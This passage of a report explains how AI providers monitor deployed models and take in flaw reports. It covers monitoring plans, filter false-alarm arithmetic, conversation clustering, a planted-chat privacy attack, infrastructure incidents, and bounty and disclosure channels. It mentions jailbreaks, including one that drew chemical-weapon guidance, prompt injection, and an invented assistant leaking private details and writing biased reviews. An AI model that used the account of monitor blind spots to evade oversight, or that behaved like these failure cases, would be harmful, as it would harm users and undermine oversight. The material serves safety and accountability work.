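The last entry in a row specifies when to revise it. The code has no separate schedule for monitoring plans, but signatories must reassess their wider safety framework every 12 months after a model goes on the market, or sooner if they have reason to think it is no longer adequate. Reasons include weaker safeguards, changed capabilities, and serious incidents or near misses, even ones involving another company's similar model. If a provider replaces its model every year, the first scheduled review may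 come when the model is about to be retired. It would be safer to revise a monitoring plan every three months, and sooner after changes or incidents like those above. Signatories must also log how and why they changed the framework, which makes it harder to weaken a commitment quietly.

The official texts and the guidelines cover the parts of a plan very unevenly:

| Part of the plan | Code of practice | Article 72 | Guidelines from Sidhu and colleagues |
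|---|---|---|---|
| Risks and assumptions | Systemic risks; conditions that would undermine the case for release | Continued compliance | Effort in proportion to risk |
| Signal | Capabilities, propensities, affordances and effects | Performance; interaction with other AI systems where relevant | Automated alerts and human reports |
| Data and retention | Example methods; no period in Measure 3.5 | Data from deployers and other sources; no period | Inputs, outputs, versions and settings; a documented deletion policy |
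| Review | Continuous, with light tests at chosen points | Throughout the system's lifetime | Continuous, periodic or after set events, depending on risk |
| Threshold | Measurable risk levels, with a safety margin | None | Tolerances for false and missed alarms |
| Owner | The framework must allocate responsibility | The provider as a whole | Escalation routes, but no named owner |
| Outside access | Detailed rules for evaluators | None | Reports from users, researchers and partners |
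| Privacy | Privacy-preserving logs as an example | Exempts sensitive operational data of police deployers | Five guidelines, from legal basis to audits |
| Revision | After 12 months, or sooner for cause | None | After updates, new contexts or new signs of risk |

### One row for Alder

This is how the row for Alder's calendar entries might look. All the names, figures and arrangements are invented.

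| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Assumption | When Alder writes a calendar entry about a sensitive staff matter, it reveals the private reason to the wrong people at most once in 1,000 entries |
| Signal | Disclosures that reviewers confirm in a random sample of 2,000 sensitive entries a week |
| Data and retention | Titles from the provider, calendar permissions from deployers; text kept for 30 days, confirmed failures for three years, counts and version numbers indefinitely |
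| Review | Every Monday |
| Threshold | Five confirmed disclosures in one week, or two weeks without data from a large deployer |
| Owner | Ines Moreau, head of the calendar feature; Tomas Lind, the safety officer, must approve the end of any restriction |
| Outside access | Two university teams may test Alder in a simulated company and see the weekly counts |
| Privacy limits | Only deployers that have agreed and told their staff; reviewers see no names |
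| Revision | Every three months, and after a new model version, a new calendar permission or an alarm |
| Action | Within one working day, give all sensitive entries the title "Meeting", inform deployers and look for the cause; if disclosures continue, stop Alder from writing such entries |

If the true rate is at the limit of 1 in 1,000, reviewers will find an average of two disclosures a week. Chance alone will produce five or more in about 5% of weeks, so the provider should expect two or three false alarms a year. If the rate doubles, the chance of an alarm rises to 37% a week, and the average wait for one is 2.7 weeks. If the rate rises fivefold, there is a 97% chance of an alarm in the first week.

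Setting the threshold at six would reduce false alarms to roughly one a year but raise the average wait after a doubling to 4.7 weeks. If Alder writes 20,000 sensitive entries a week, a doubled rate means 40 disclosures a week, so with the higher threshold about 80 more people would have private matters disclosed before the alarm. After a false alarm, some meetings have dull titles for a few days and a few people look for a fault that does not exist. Five is the better choice here because the first response causes little disruption and is easy to reverse. If the only possible response were to switch Alder off, six might be better.

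Suppose a new version doubles the rate, and reviewers find three disclosures in the first week, four in the second and six in the third. On the third Monday, Moreau switches sensitive entries to the neutral title. Her team reruns the failed requests and finds that the new version copies the reason for a meeting into its title whenever the user asks for a "clear" one. About 120 disclosures have happened by then. The team corrects the behaviour and tests it, and Lind agrees to restore normal titles. The row is then due for revision. Since a particular wording caused the failure, Moreau might add a second signal that counts only requests with similar wording.

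Even this row is incomplete, because it covers only the deployers that agreed to share data, and they may be more careful with their calendars than the rest. Reviewing 2,000 entries at 30 seconds each takes nearly 17 hours a week, so the provider could not check hundreds of assumptions this thoroughly. It would have to reserve such reviews for the failures that matter most and monitor the rest with signals that take less work to collect.

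### What providers publish

No provider's public safety framework seems to contain anything as specific as this row. Two studies have examined these frameworks, and both warn that their findings cover what companies publish, not what companies do internally.

Sidhu and colleagues surveyed the frameworks and related policies of 11 developers and classified each practice as explicit, ambiguous or absent. Eight explicitly offer rewards for finding flaws, seven describe monitoring users and six describe monitoring the model's outputs. Six have channels for outside reports, five explicitly mention red teaming and four have routes for employees to escalate concerns. Only Microsoft and NVIDIA describe ways to trace a model's outputs or behaviour downstream.

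*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it does not mention, 50% on one it covers moderately well and 100% on one where its coverage is exemplary. Vague promises such as "we may consider" score lower than firm ones. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A framework that matched the best score on every criterion would reach 54%, so companies could improve considerably by adopting one another's practices.

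Several criteria correspond closely to entries in a monitoring plan:

| Criterion | Highest score | Companies at 10% or below |
|---|---|---|
| States how often it will evaluate capabilities | Anthropic, 100% | 7 of 12 |
| Monitors whether safeguards still work | Anthropic and OpenAI, 43% | 6 of 12 |
| Sets measurable thresholds for safeguards against misuse | No company above 10% | 12 of 12 |
| Names the people who own each risk | Microsoft, 75% | 7 of 12 |
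| Has a process for finding new kinds of risk after release | Meta and Cohere, 50% | 9 of 12 |
| Adds newly found risks to its assessments | Meta, 75% | 10 of 12 |
| Promises not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings | All companies, 0% | 12 of 12 |

The two studies can differ sharply on the same company. Sidhu and colleagues found no explicit monitoring practice at Meta, while Stelling and colleagues ranked it fourth overall and gave it the highest score for dealing with newly found risks. Sidhu and colleagues looked for particular practices, such as bug bounties, whereas Stelling and colleagues also gave credit for describing how the company would assess risk.

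The scores involve judgement, and they measure whether a framework describes a process, not how good the process is. Stelling and colleagues did the study at SaferAI, which helped write G42's framework, which came third. They assessed the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

Public documents can also understate or overstate what a company does. Sidhu and colleagues found no mention of user monitoring in Anthropic's framework, but Rao and colleagues discuss Clio, a tool Anthropic uses to study patterns in how people use its models. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, despite committing in its framework to share evaluation results. The EU's AI Office is better placed to check what companies do, because signatories of the code must give it their unredacted frameworks.

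## Detecting failures in live use

A provider usually looks for failures with a series of checks. Sidhu and colleagues describe the automated ones: fast filters screen requests and answers as people use the model, slower software re-examines what the filters flag, and other software periodically analyses stored logs. People investigate the remaining alerts, and users complain about failures that the software did not detect.

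| Stage | When it happens | What it catches best | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filters | Before or just after the user sees an answer | Familiar kinds of harmful text | New kinds of failure; harm that depends on context |
| Slower review | Seconds to hours later | False alarms from the filters | Whatever the filters let through |
| Log analysis | Every few days or weeks | Patterns across many conversations | Single rare events; conversations the provider doesn't hold |
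| Human investigation | Hours to weeks later | Causes, and failures that fit no category | Most conversations, because there are too many to read |
| User complaints | At any time | Failures that annoy the user | Harm that the user doesn't notice, welcomes or causes to someone else |

Some failures can slip past all five methods. One example is the meeting title in which Alder reveals Quinn's improvement plan. The filter doesn't flag the words, so the slower review never receives the conversation. Log analysis groups it with thousands of other bookings. The manager got the meeting room and has no reason to complain. Quinn does, but she wasn't using Alder, so she has no feedback button to press.

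### Why rare dangers produce so many false alarms

Filters do much worse on rare failures than their accuracy suggests. In this invented example, people have 100 million conversations with a model every day, and 10 of them are truly dangerous. The filter catches 90% of dangerous conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Each day it produces

10 × 0.9 = 9 true alerts, and

99,999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 100,000 false alerts.

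Only about one alert in 11,000 points to a dangerous conversation. If checking an alert takes two minutes, the provider needs more than 400 people working eight hours a day to check them all. It could block every flagged conversation automatically, but that would interrupt about 100,000 harmless conversations a day to stop nine dangerous ones.

The same filter would be useful against a common failure. If one conversation in 1,000 contained the failure, the filter would produce 90,000 true alerts and 99,900 false ones, so nearly half of its alerts would be real. A provider can therefore learn little from a filter's detection rate and false-alarm rate without some idea of how common the failure is.

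Suppose the provider adds a larger model that reads each flagged conversation in full and keeps 90% of the true alerts but only 1% of the false ones.

| Per day | Filter alone | Filter and slower review |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous conversations found | 9 | 8.1 |
| Dangerous conversations missed | 1 | 1.9 |
| False alerts that reach staff | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 1 in 11,000 | 1 in 124 |
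| Staff needed | 417 | 4 |

The review makes the work manageable, but it causes the provider to miss about 330 more dangerous conversations a year. The provider can catch most of these by making the filter more sensitive. A filter that caught 99% of dangerous conversations and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones would raise the total found to 8.9 a day. However, the larger model would have to read a million conversations a day, and staff would have to check 10,000 false alerts a day.

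This calculation also assumes that the two stages make unrelated mistakes. If the filter flags a chemistry lesson, the larger model may flag it for the same reason, especially if their training was similar. If the review dismissed only 90% of false alerts, 10,000 a day would reach staff even with the original filter.

The review misses any conversation that the filter didn't flag. Staff can find common failures by checking a random sample of unflagged conversations. But if the filter misses one dangerous conversation a day, a random sample of 100,000 has only a 0.1% chance of containing it.

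### Finding patterns nobody looked for

Developers can build a filter only for failures they have thought of. To find others, a provider can group similar conversations and look for groups it did not expect. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how Anthropic does this with its own models:

1. A small model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what task the user wants done, leaving out private details.
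2. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm then sorts them into groups.
3. A larger model reads a sample of answers from each group and writes a title and a short description.
4. A model arranges the groups into a hierarchy, so that an analyst can start with "writing assistance" and work down to something much more specific.

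Processing 100,000 conversations this way cost about $49 at 2024 prices. At that rate, analysing all 100 million daily conversations in the example would cost about $49,000 a day, so a provider might prefer to analyse a sample.

Grouping conversations can reveal misuse that looks harmless in any one of them. Clio found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated, concluded that the accounts were working together to produce spam, and removed them. Anthropic also ran Clio after it released a model in October 2024 that could operate a computer, because it did not expect its tests to have covered every risk.

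Another use is to check the filters. Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate how concerning each conversation was and compared the average rating of each group with how often Anthropic's filters flagged it. The two measures generally agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, but the filters wrongly flagged advice on CVs, programming questions related to security, and combat statistics from Dungeons & Dragons. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of conversations in a group about unconstrained role-play with sensitive themes. The model's ratings are an imperfect standard, although they agreed fairly well with human ratings on a set of 200 conversations.

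To measure Clio's accuracy, the team generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics in 15 languages. Clio assigned 94% of them to the correct topic out of 20 broad options, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set about harmful topics, its accuracy was 84%. The lower figure may partly reflect poor test data, because the model that wrote the conversations tended to avoid these topics.

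These figures apply only to what conversations are about. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that nobody validated the original system, since renamed Anthropic Insights, on questions about the model's behaviour or the user's emotions. The appendix also says that the tool's descriptions tend to exaggerate problems, partly because its instructions favour naming harm clearly. For example, it might describe ordinary legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice". If the tool is asked what Claude did wrong and can't answer "nothing", it will find a fault in every conversation.

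Group size is also a poor measure of how common a problem is. Two runs on the same data produce different groups, and each conversation goes into only one group, although Anthropic estimates that about 10% of conversations on its Claude.ai service cover several topics. Anthropic recommends measuring frequency with a classifier that has fixed categories and using the groups to understand what those categories contain. A sensible procedure for Alder would be to find a problem through grouping, define it, and then count it.

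Grouping also doesn't help find the 10 dangerous conversations a day. A random sample of one million would probably contain none of them, and if it did contain one, a single conversation would not form a group. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can't identify a lone example of extreme misuse or prove that a pattern is absent.

### How much privacy costs

Grouped summaries let a provider study how people use a model without staff reading their conversations. Clio also drops groups with too few accounts or conversations, and another model removes group descriptions that contain private information. In a test on 5,000 conversations, an automated auditor found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the individual summaries and none of the group descriptions.

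Safety work needs more detail, so when Anthropic uses Clio to look for misuse, it switches off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. Otherwise, the staff could discover a spam network but could not remove it.

Even the more private version may leak information under deliberate attack. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes an attack on a local copy of Clio that contained artificial medical chats. The attacker knew a patient's age, gender and one symptom, and planted chats designed to make the group description reveal the patient's illness. The attack worked for up to 65% of patients, and its answers were almost always correct.

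Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical on the live system. The planted chats would have to be selected in a random sample of an enormous number of conversations, and outsiders learn the sampling period only after a study. Anthropic also gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from data it was about to publish, and they identified nobody. Annamalai and colleagues respond that this audit did not rule out their attack, and that outside researchers or their acquaintances could know a study's design in advance. The 65% figure is not an estimate for the live system, and the attack succeeded less often when the local copy contained more chats. Still, the figure suggests users' privacy depends heavily on how hard it is to get enough planted chats into the sample.

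Google researchers have developed a version with a mathematical guarantee. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, use differential privacy, which limits how much any one conversation can affect the published results. A method M satisfies it if, for any two datasets x and x′ that differ by one conversation, and any set of possible results E,

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ.

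When ε and δ are small, any given result is almost equally likely whether or not the data include a particular person's conversation. Urania achieves this by adding random noise to the group centres, group sizes and keyword counts. Each conversation contributes at most five keywords from a list chosen beforehand, and the model that writes the descriptions receives only the most common keywords in each group.

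The guarantee makes it safer to publish the method's results but probably makes the method less useful for finding new failures, because small groups tend to disappear and a failure that few people have encountered is unlikely to have its own keyword. The loss may be slight for broader patterns. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026), a Google study of image requests, reports that evaluators preferred Urania's summaries to those of a method without the guarantee. That method was a simplified imitation of Clio, since Anthropic had not released Clio's code. *SHIP* (2026) compares several methods with this guarantee and adds a hierarchy of groups to Urania.

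Strict privacy also makes a detection tool's mistakes harder to find. *Enabling independent research* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how teams from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR each studied about 250,000 Claude conversations through Anthropic Insights. The researchers first tried their questions on a public dataset, where they could compare the results with the conversations. Some questions that worked there produced misleading groups on the Claude data, which nobody could read to check. Anthropic withheld all the results for one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that the wording was at fault.

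### Failures that people notice first

People still find many of the failures that automated monitors miss. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) analysed incidents at Microsoft between June 2020 and February 2024. People reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, the figure Sidhu and colleagues cite, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. The AI services were newer, with nearly half still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of software.

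The monitors also raised more false alarms. In the AI services, 11.0% of the incidents they reported were false, compared with 6.6% of those that people reported. Both figures are much lower than the false-alarm share in the invented example because these monitors detect a different kind of problem. One of them raises an alert when more than 4% of a service's calls fail within an hour, which is much easier to detect than 10 bad conversations among 100 million.

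Most of the incidents behind the 38.3% figure probably did not involve harmful answers, although the figure is often taken as evidence about them. Among the severe incidents that the researchers examined closely, 49.8% involved poor performance, such as slow or unavailable services, and 35.7% involved failed deployments. Only 14.5% involved bad output, including 3.8% in which a content filter malfunctioned. The study also could not count failures that neither people nor monitors detected.

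Bad output can come from the infrastructure that runs a model as well as from the model itself. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how three infrastructure faults made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025.

| Fault | Began | What happened | Fixed | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | 5 August | Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer inputs | 4 September, reaching Anthropic's own platforms and Google Cloud by 16 September | 30–42 days |
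| Corrupted output | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions, and code contained obvious errors | 2 September | 8 days |
| Word selection | 25 or 26 August | Software sometimes discarded the most probable next word-piece | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 | 9–18 days |

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their complaints from the usual variation in feedback. The routing fault initially affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic increased that share, which peaked at 16% two days later. After a request went to the wrong server, the user's follow-up questions tended to go there too. Some people therefore had a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing, which made the complaints look contradictory. Anthropic did not immediately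 connect the surge in complaints with the traffic change.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. They were also too noisy to detect a small decline. As a hypothetical example, suppose Claude normally passes 80% of test questions, but only 70% of those sent to the wrong server. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall pass rate falls by only 0.08 percentage points. With 10,000 test questions, chance alone typically moves the result by about 0.4 points. If 16% of requests were misrouted, the pass rate would fall by 1.6 points, which would be much easier to detect, provided the test questions went through the same routing system as real requests.

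Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis by limiting the access Anthropic's engineers had to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. As a result, the engineers often could not examine the failures people were complaining about. The failures were also hard to reproduce. With the word-selection fault, the same request could work once and fail the next time, and the behaviour changed depending on whether debugging tools were on.

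Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous tests on the systems that serve real users, and better tools for investigating complaints without sacrificing privacy. Users can help by submitting the faulty conversation with their complaint. For Alder, a button to share only the current conversation would give engineers the evidence they need without giving them access to everyone's logs.

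### Testing the detection system

A provider can't work out its detection rate from live alerts alone, because it doesn't know how many failures it missed. The practical solution is to plant known cases and count how many the system finds. Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio's privacy auditor in a similar way. They took group descriptions that contained nothing private and added fictional private details to some of them. The auditor classified 98% of 1,237 examples correctly.

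Suppose Alder's provider plants 200 artificial conversations in which someone misuses the assistant. All the figures here are invented. The filter flags 180, the slower review keeps 162 of those, and staff recognise 146. Together, the three stages find 73% of the planted cases, with a margin of error of about six percentage points. Counting the cases at each stage also shows the provider where they were lost. If staff had recognised only 80 of the 162, helping staff recognise misuse would have been more urgent than improving the filter.

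Several details affect whether such a test is informative:

- People who did not build the filter should write some of the cases, because its developers will tend to write the kind they designed it to catch.
- The test should include harmless conversations that look suspicious, such as the Dungeons & Dragons statistics, to measure false alarms.
- Staff should not know which alerts are artificial, but software must identify them before anyone suspends an account or calls the police.
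- The provider should plant few cases at a time. If staff normally receive 1,000 false alerts and eight real ones a day, 20 planted cases raise the share worth acting on from under 1% to nearly 3%, and staff may become more attentive than usual.

The result applies only to the kinds of failure that the provider planted. A provider could detect 73% of familiar misuse and still miss every case of a kind nobody has imagined. The provider should also repeat the test after changing the model or any part of the chain, since a filter that worked on one model's answers may do worse on the next model's.

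Providers can also use planted cases to measure time to detection. The provider introduces a fault at a known time into a copy of the system that no customer uses, sends realistic requests through it, and records when somebody recognises the problem. Suppose it plants ten faults. Staff find six after half a day and two after five days, and they have not found the other two after 30 days. The mean detection time of 1.6 days covers only the eight faults they found, so it is more informative to report that staff found 60% within a day and 80% within a week, while 20% remained undetected after 30 days.

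For real failures, the provider should record when the fault began, when its first sign appeared, when somebody recognised it, and when the harm stopped. The first complaints about Claude's routing fault came within days at most, but Anthropic opened its investigation only in late August, roughly three weeks after the fault began. Anthropic's public incident notice, *Model output quality* (2025), marked the fault as resolved on 17 September, 43 days after it began. Some of the earliest complaints may have had nothing to do with the fault, but the dates suggest that Anthropic lost more time interpreting complaints than waiting for them, so faster filters would not have helped much. The provider should also record the number of affected requests, because one day with 16% of requests affected does as much damage as 20 days with 0.8% affected, if traffic is constant.

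### Where the provider can't look

A provider that publishes a model's weights loses most of its means of detecting failures, because people can run the model on their own computers, remove its filters and keep no logs. Download counts don't reveal how often people use a copy or what they use it for. Pratt and Tanjaya, in *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, found little evidence that anyone systematically tracks and shares how people use such models. They suggest surveys, user research, and watermarks or other identifiers that make a model's output recognisable. These can show who uses a model and roughly for what, but they are too slow and incomplete to replace a filter. A provider can still test its own copy on realistic tasks and ask large deployers to report failures, but it shouldn't treat an absence of reports as evidence of safety.

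Models that stay on the provider's servers can also be hard to monitor when deployers hold the useful logs. Privacy law, contracts and competition can keep deployers from sharing them, and some customers have agreements under which the provider keeps no data. Anthropic's published Clio results covered individual users and left out business customers. Its safety investigations included some traffic from customers who connect their own software to Claude, but not from certain accounts with no-retention agreements. The 2026 studies by outside researchers also left out business customers. Alder's provider sells it to companies, so almost all of its use would fall into this gap. The provider could offer deployers the detection software to run on their own logs and ask them to share only counts and confirmed failures.

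Even complete logs would not reveal harm that is visible only across many conversations or outside them. If Alder described women's work slightly less favourably than men's when it drafted staff reviews, each review might look reasonable on its own. The provider would have to compare thousands of reviews or test Alder with pairs that differed only in the employee's gender. Grouping the conversations by topic would only produce a large group called "writing performance reviews". Clio also can't follow a user who divides a harmful project among several companies' models, and it has no information about what people do after the conversation ends.

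Sidhu and colleagues argue that detecting some of these diffuse harms depends entirely on reports from the people affected. A report may reach a deployer as an ordinary complaint, or go to the police or a journalist and never reach the provider. Companies collect feedback from their users, but Pratt and Tanjaya found that they rarely publish summaries of it. An employee who suspects that Alder treated her unfairly may therefore have no way of knowing that hundreds of others have made the same complaint.

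## Taking in flaw reports from outside

An employee who suspects that Alder treated her unfairly needs somewhere to send her complaint, and somebody has to compare it with others. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) propose a mechanism for this called aggregated individual reporting. People who interact with a particular AI system report anything that seems wrong, and whoever runs the mechanism pools the reports to look for patterns. A few hundred complaints about staff reviews, mostly from women, would give the provider good reason to test how Alder writes about women.

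Outsiders with technical skills can demonstrate a flaw as well as report it. Longpre and colleagues point out that they are more independent and far more numerous than a provider's own testers, know about subjects and communities that the staff don't, and can start work as soon as a problem emerges. Some want a bounty or publicity, though, so a provider still has to check their reports.

### From submission to publication

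The provider first needs a public channel for reporting flaws. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the published policies of 264 companies whose products rely substantially on AI. They found no public channel at 36% of them. Another 40% paid for valid reports through bug bounties, 16% had a formal policy but paid nothing, and the remaining 8% gave little more than a contact address. Among companies that develop their own large models, only 8% lacked a channel.

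The provider also has to state its scope, meaning the systems and kinds of problem it will consider. Only 48 of the companies mentioned AI-specific problems at all, and they treated them very differently:

| Kind of problem | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection (planting instructions in what the model reads) | 10 | 4 |
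| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks (wording that gets past a model's safeguards) | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements that the model makes up) | 1 | 6 |

Companies mostly accept reports of flaws that resemble ordinary security problems. Google explains in its policy that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. Only 5% of companies accepted reports about discrimination, toxic content or misinformation, yet these made up 41% of the publicly reported AI incidents that Piao and colleagues linked to these companies. The incident figures come from a database that relies heavily on news coverage, so newsworthy problems are probably overrepresented.

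Scope can also lag years behind research. Researchers published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no company explicitly put such attacks in scope until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. Piao and colleagues acknowledge that the two companies may have accepted these reports earlier under general terms, but researchers still went seven years without a clear answer on whether the attacks were in scope. A provider can avoid part of this delay by stating, as Hugging Face does, that its list of categories is not exhaustive.

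Researchers need legal protection because testing a safeguard often means asking for things that the terms of use forbid. A safe harbour is a promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith and follow stated rules. Two-thirds of the policies that mentioned AI included one, compared with 18% of the others. However, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) warns that this protection may not clearly cover jailbreaks, because companies often exclude them from their security programmes. A provider that doesn't want to pay for jailbreak reports can still promise not to sue the people who submit them.

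After a report arrives, the provider should acknowledge it and say when it will reply in full, but some providers don't. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI (now SpaceXAI) about a universal jailbreak, one that works on a wide variety of harmful requests. The email included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automated response. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of liability discourages companies from answering, since a record of a known risk could later help someone sue. This is a guess about motive, and companies might also fail to answer because they have too few staff handling reports.

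Triage (deciding which reports deserve attention) has become harder. *AI Bug Report Slop Floods Apple And Hides A $200K MacOS Flaw* (Leong, 2026) describes machine-generated reports overwhelming security teams. But a provider shouldn't reject reports just because a machine wrote them, since some have been accurate, including ones about radare2. It makes more sense to ask for evidence that staff can reproduce quickly.

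One reproduced failure may not be enough to make a report about an AI system useful. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) gives the example of a spam filter. Everyone expects it to make mistakes, so a report of one missed email is of little use, but a simple recipe for getting any email past it is valuable. Some outputs, however, are unacceptable even once, so the triage team has to judge both how often a failure happens and how bad a single occurrence would be.

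The provider then repairs the flaw if it can, records it in its own register, checks whether the law requires it to notify the authorities, and warns other affected providers. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. Publication is the last step and the most disputed.

### The DEF CON exercise

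Software companies have used a similar procedure, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, for about 30 years. A researcher reports a vulnerability privately, and the company gets time to fix it before the public learns about it. Cattell and colleagues proposed extending this to AI flaws that are not security problems, such as bias. They define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated intent and scope. This definition is narrower than one that covers any policy breach, and it can be applied only if the provider has said what the model is for. Their procedure, coordinated flaw disclosure, therefore starts with a detailed model card (a document much like a system card). It also adds an independent panel to settle disputes.

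*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of this idea at the DEF CON hacking conference in Las Vegas in August 2024. The target was OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, combined with a filter called WildGuard. The organisers gave OLMo a model card with deliberately unachievable claims and challenged people to disprove them. To win a bounty, participants had to show that a problem was important, support it with evidence and explain how it contradicted the card. The software logged every prompt and answer, so participants could not hide failed attempts.

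Over two days, 495 participants submitted 200 reports and won $7,400 of the $10,000 available. The panel sent most reports back at the first stage of review, typically because they showed a single success with a known kind of attack. It then introduced $50 bounties for interesting single prompts and kept $500 bounties for systematic failures. Participants could mass-produce jailbreaks and collect $50 for each, so by the end of the first day the panel had stopped paying for single ones. These changes frustrated one security engineer, who still demonstrated several systematic failures and earned $2,350 in total.

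The best-known change to OLMo's documentation came from a participant with a background in policy research. The model card was worded so broadly that it seemed to endorse using OLMo for legal advice. The participant showed that OLMo readily gave such advice, some of it wrong or invented, and the institute changed the card to rule out this use. McGregor and colleagues expect the change to prevent harm among responsible users. But the new wording didn't stop OLMo from giving legal advice, so it helps only people who read the card. The institute had already ruled out legal advice in another document, which participants hadn't seen.

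The reports also exposed a set-up mistake that testing WildGuard or OLMo alone would not have revealed. WildGuard was supposed to trigger a guaranteed refusal when it detected a harmful request. Instead, the organisers had connected it so that OLMo was prompted to answer again with added instructions to refuse, which made jailbreaks easier.

Participants at DEF CON could discuss rejected reports with the panel face to face, and some learned to write good reports by doing so. A provider that runs only an online form should expect weaker reports unless it publishes examples and gives feedback. It should also expect people to look for flaws that interest them. The hackers at DEF CON concentrated on getting past the filter, and an event for lawyers or nurses would probably have uncovered different flaws.

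### Bounties, forms and coordinators

Bug bounties can attract skilled people to slow, difficult work, but they often come with restrictions. OpenAI and Anthropic both pay for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, researchers must first be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement, and Anthropic's terms restrict them from discussing jailbreaks even after the company has fixed them. The companies also grade the findings themselves, using criteria that researchers can't see. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have both reported flaws and are arguing for reform, but they quote the programmes' terms directly.

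Anthropic handles jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks differently. Its channel for reporting them in Claude Fable 5 pays nothing but requires no such agreement. Anyone can submit a jailbreak, tell other affected companies about it and publish it after coordinating the timing with Anthropic.

An open form is the simplest option for ordinary users, but a form inside a product may collect too little information to be useful. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's in-product form, they could flag a bad answer but not explain the method that had produced it.

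A central coordinator handles flaws that several companies share. The best-known is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has coordinated the repair of software vulnerabilities since 1988. The university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains the process for AI. Experts review a report and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected developers and the companies that build on their models. They can also give the flaw a standard identification number and publish a notice about it.

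| | Bug bounty | Open form | Central coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main strength | Rewards difficult work | Anyone can use it | Can alert every affected provider |
| Main weakness | May restrict who takes part and what they publish | Attracts many weak reports | Depends on providers to cooperate |
| Best suited to | Severe flaws that take skill to find | Problems that users notice | Flaws that several models share |

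A large provider needs all three. The US government may add another channel. House Science Committee Republicans' *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* summarises a bill that would have NIST run a voluntary reporting programme and a national database. The Office of Rep. Deborah Ross, a sponsor, describes the programme as a way for developers to disclose vulnerabilities in their own models, so it may be less useful to outsiders.

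### FLARE-AI

FLARE-AI is an attempt to connect these channels, so that a researcher can write one report and send it to everyone concerned. To design it, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems run or proposed by AI developers, security organisations and incident databases. Between June and August 2025 they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had found before. The team identified five problems:

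| Problem | What the team found | FLARE-AI's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Channels are hard to find and understand | Many AI researchers didn't know their options; only 3 of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports | A directory of 15 reporting systems; contact details are optional |
| Scope is unclear | Systems accept different problems and classify them differently | Accepts all flaws, vulnerabilities, hazards and incidents |
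| Forms collect inconsistent information | Forms have between 7 and 53 fields, yet most don't ask for details such as how the user reached the model | 6 required fields and up to 30 in all |
| Recipients rarely coordinate | Researchers must fill in overlapping forms for each company | One machine-readable report for many recipients |
| Some evidence is illegal to hold | Few systems advise people who find that a model produces child sexual abuse material | Directs them to the proper authorities |

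People reporting flaws wanted a short form, while the companies receiving the reports wanted more detail. As a compromise, FLARE-AI shows reporters only the questions that apply to their case.

The form has eight steps and begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A reporter who answers yes to the last question can't continue with the normal form. The other two answers determine the type of report. A flaw that has caused harm counts as a real-world incident, or as a security incident if someone could exploit it. A flaw that hasn't yet caused harm counts as a hazard, or as a vulnerability if someone could exploit it.

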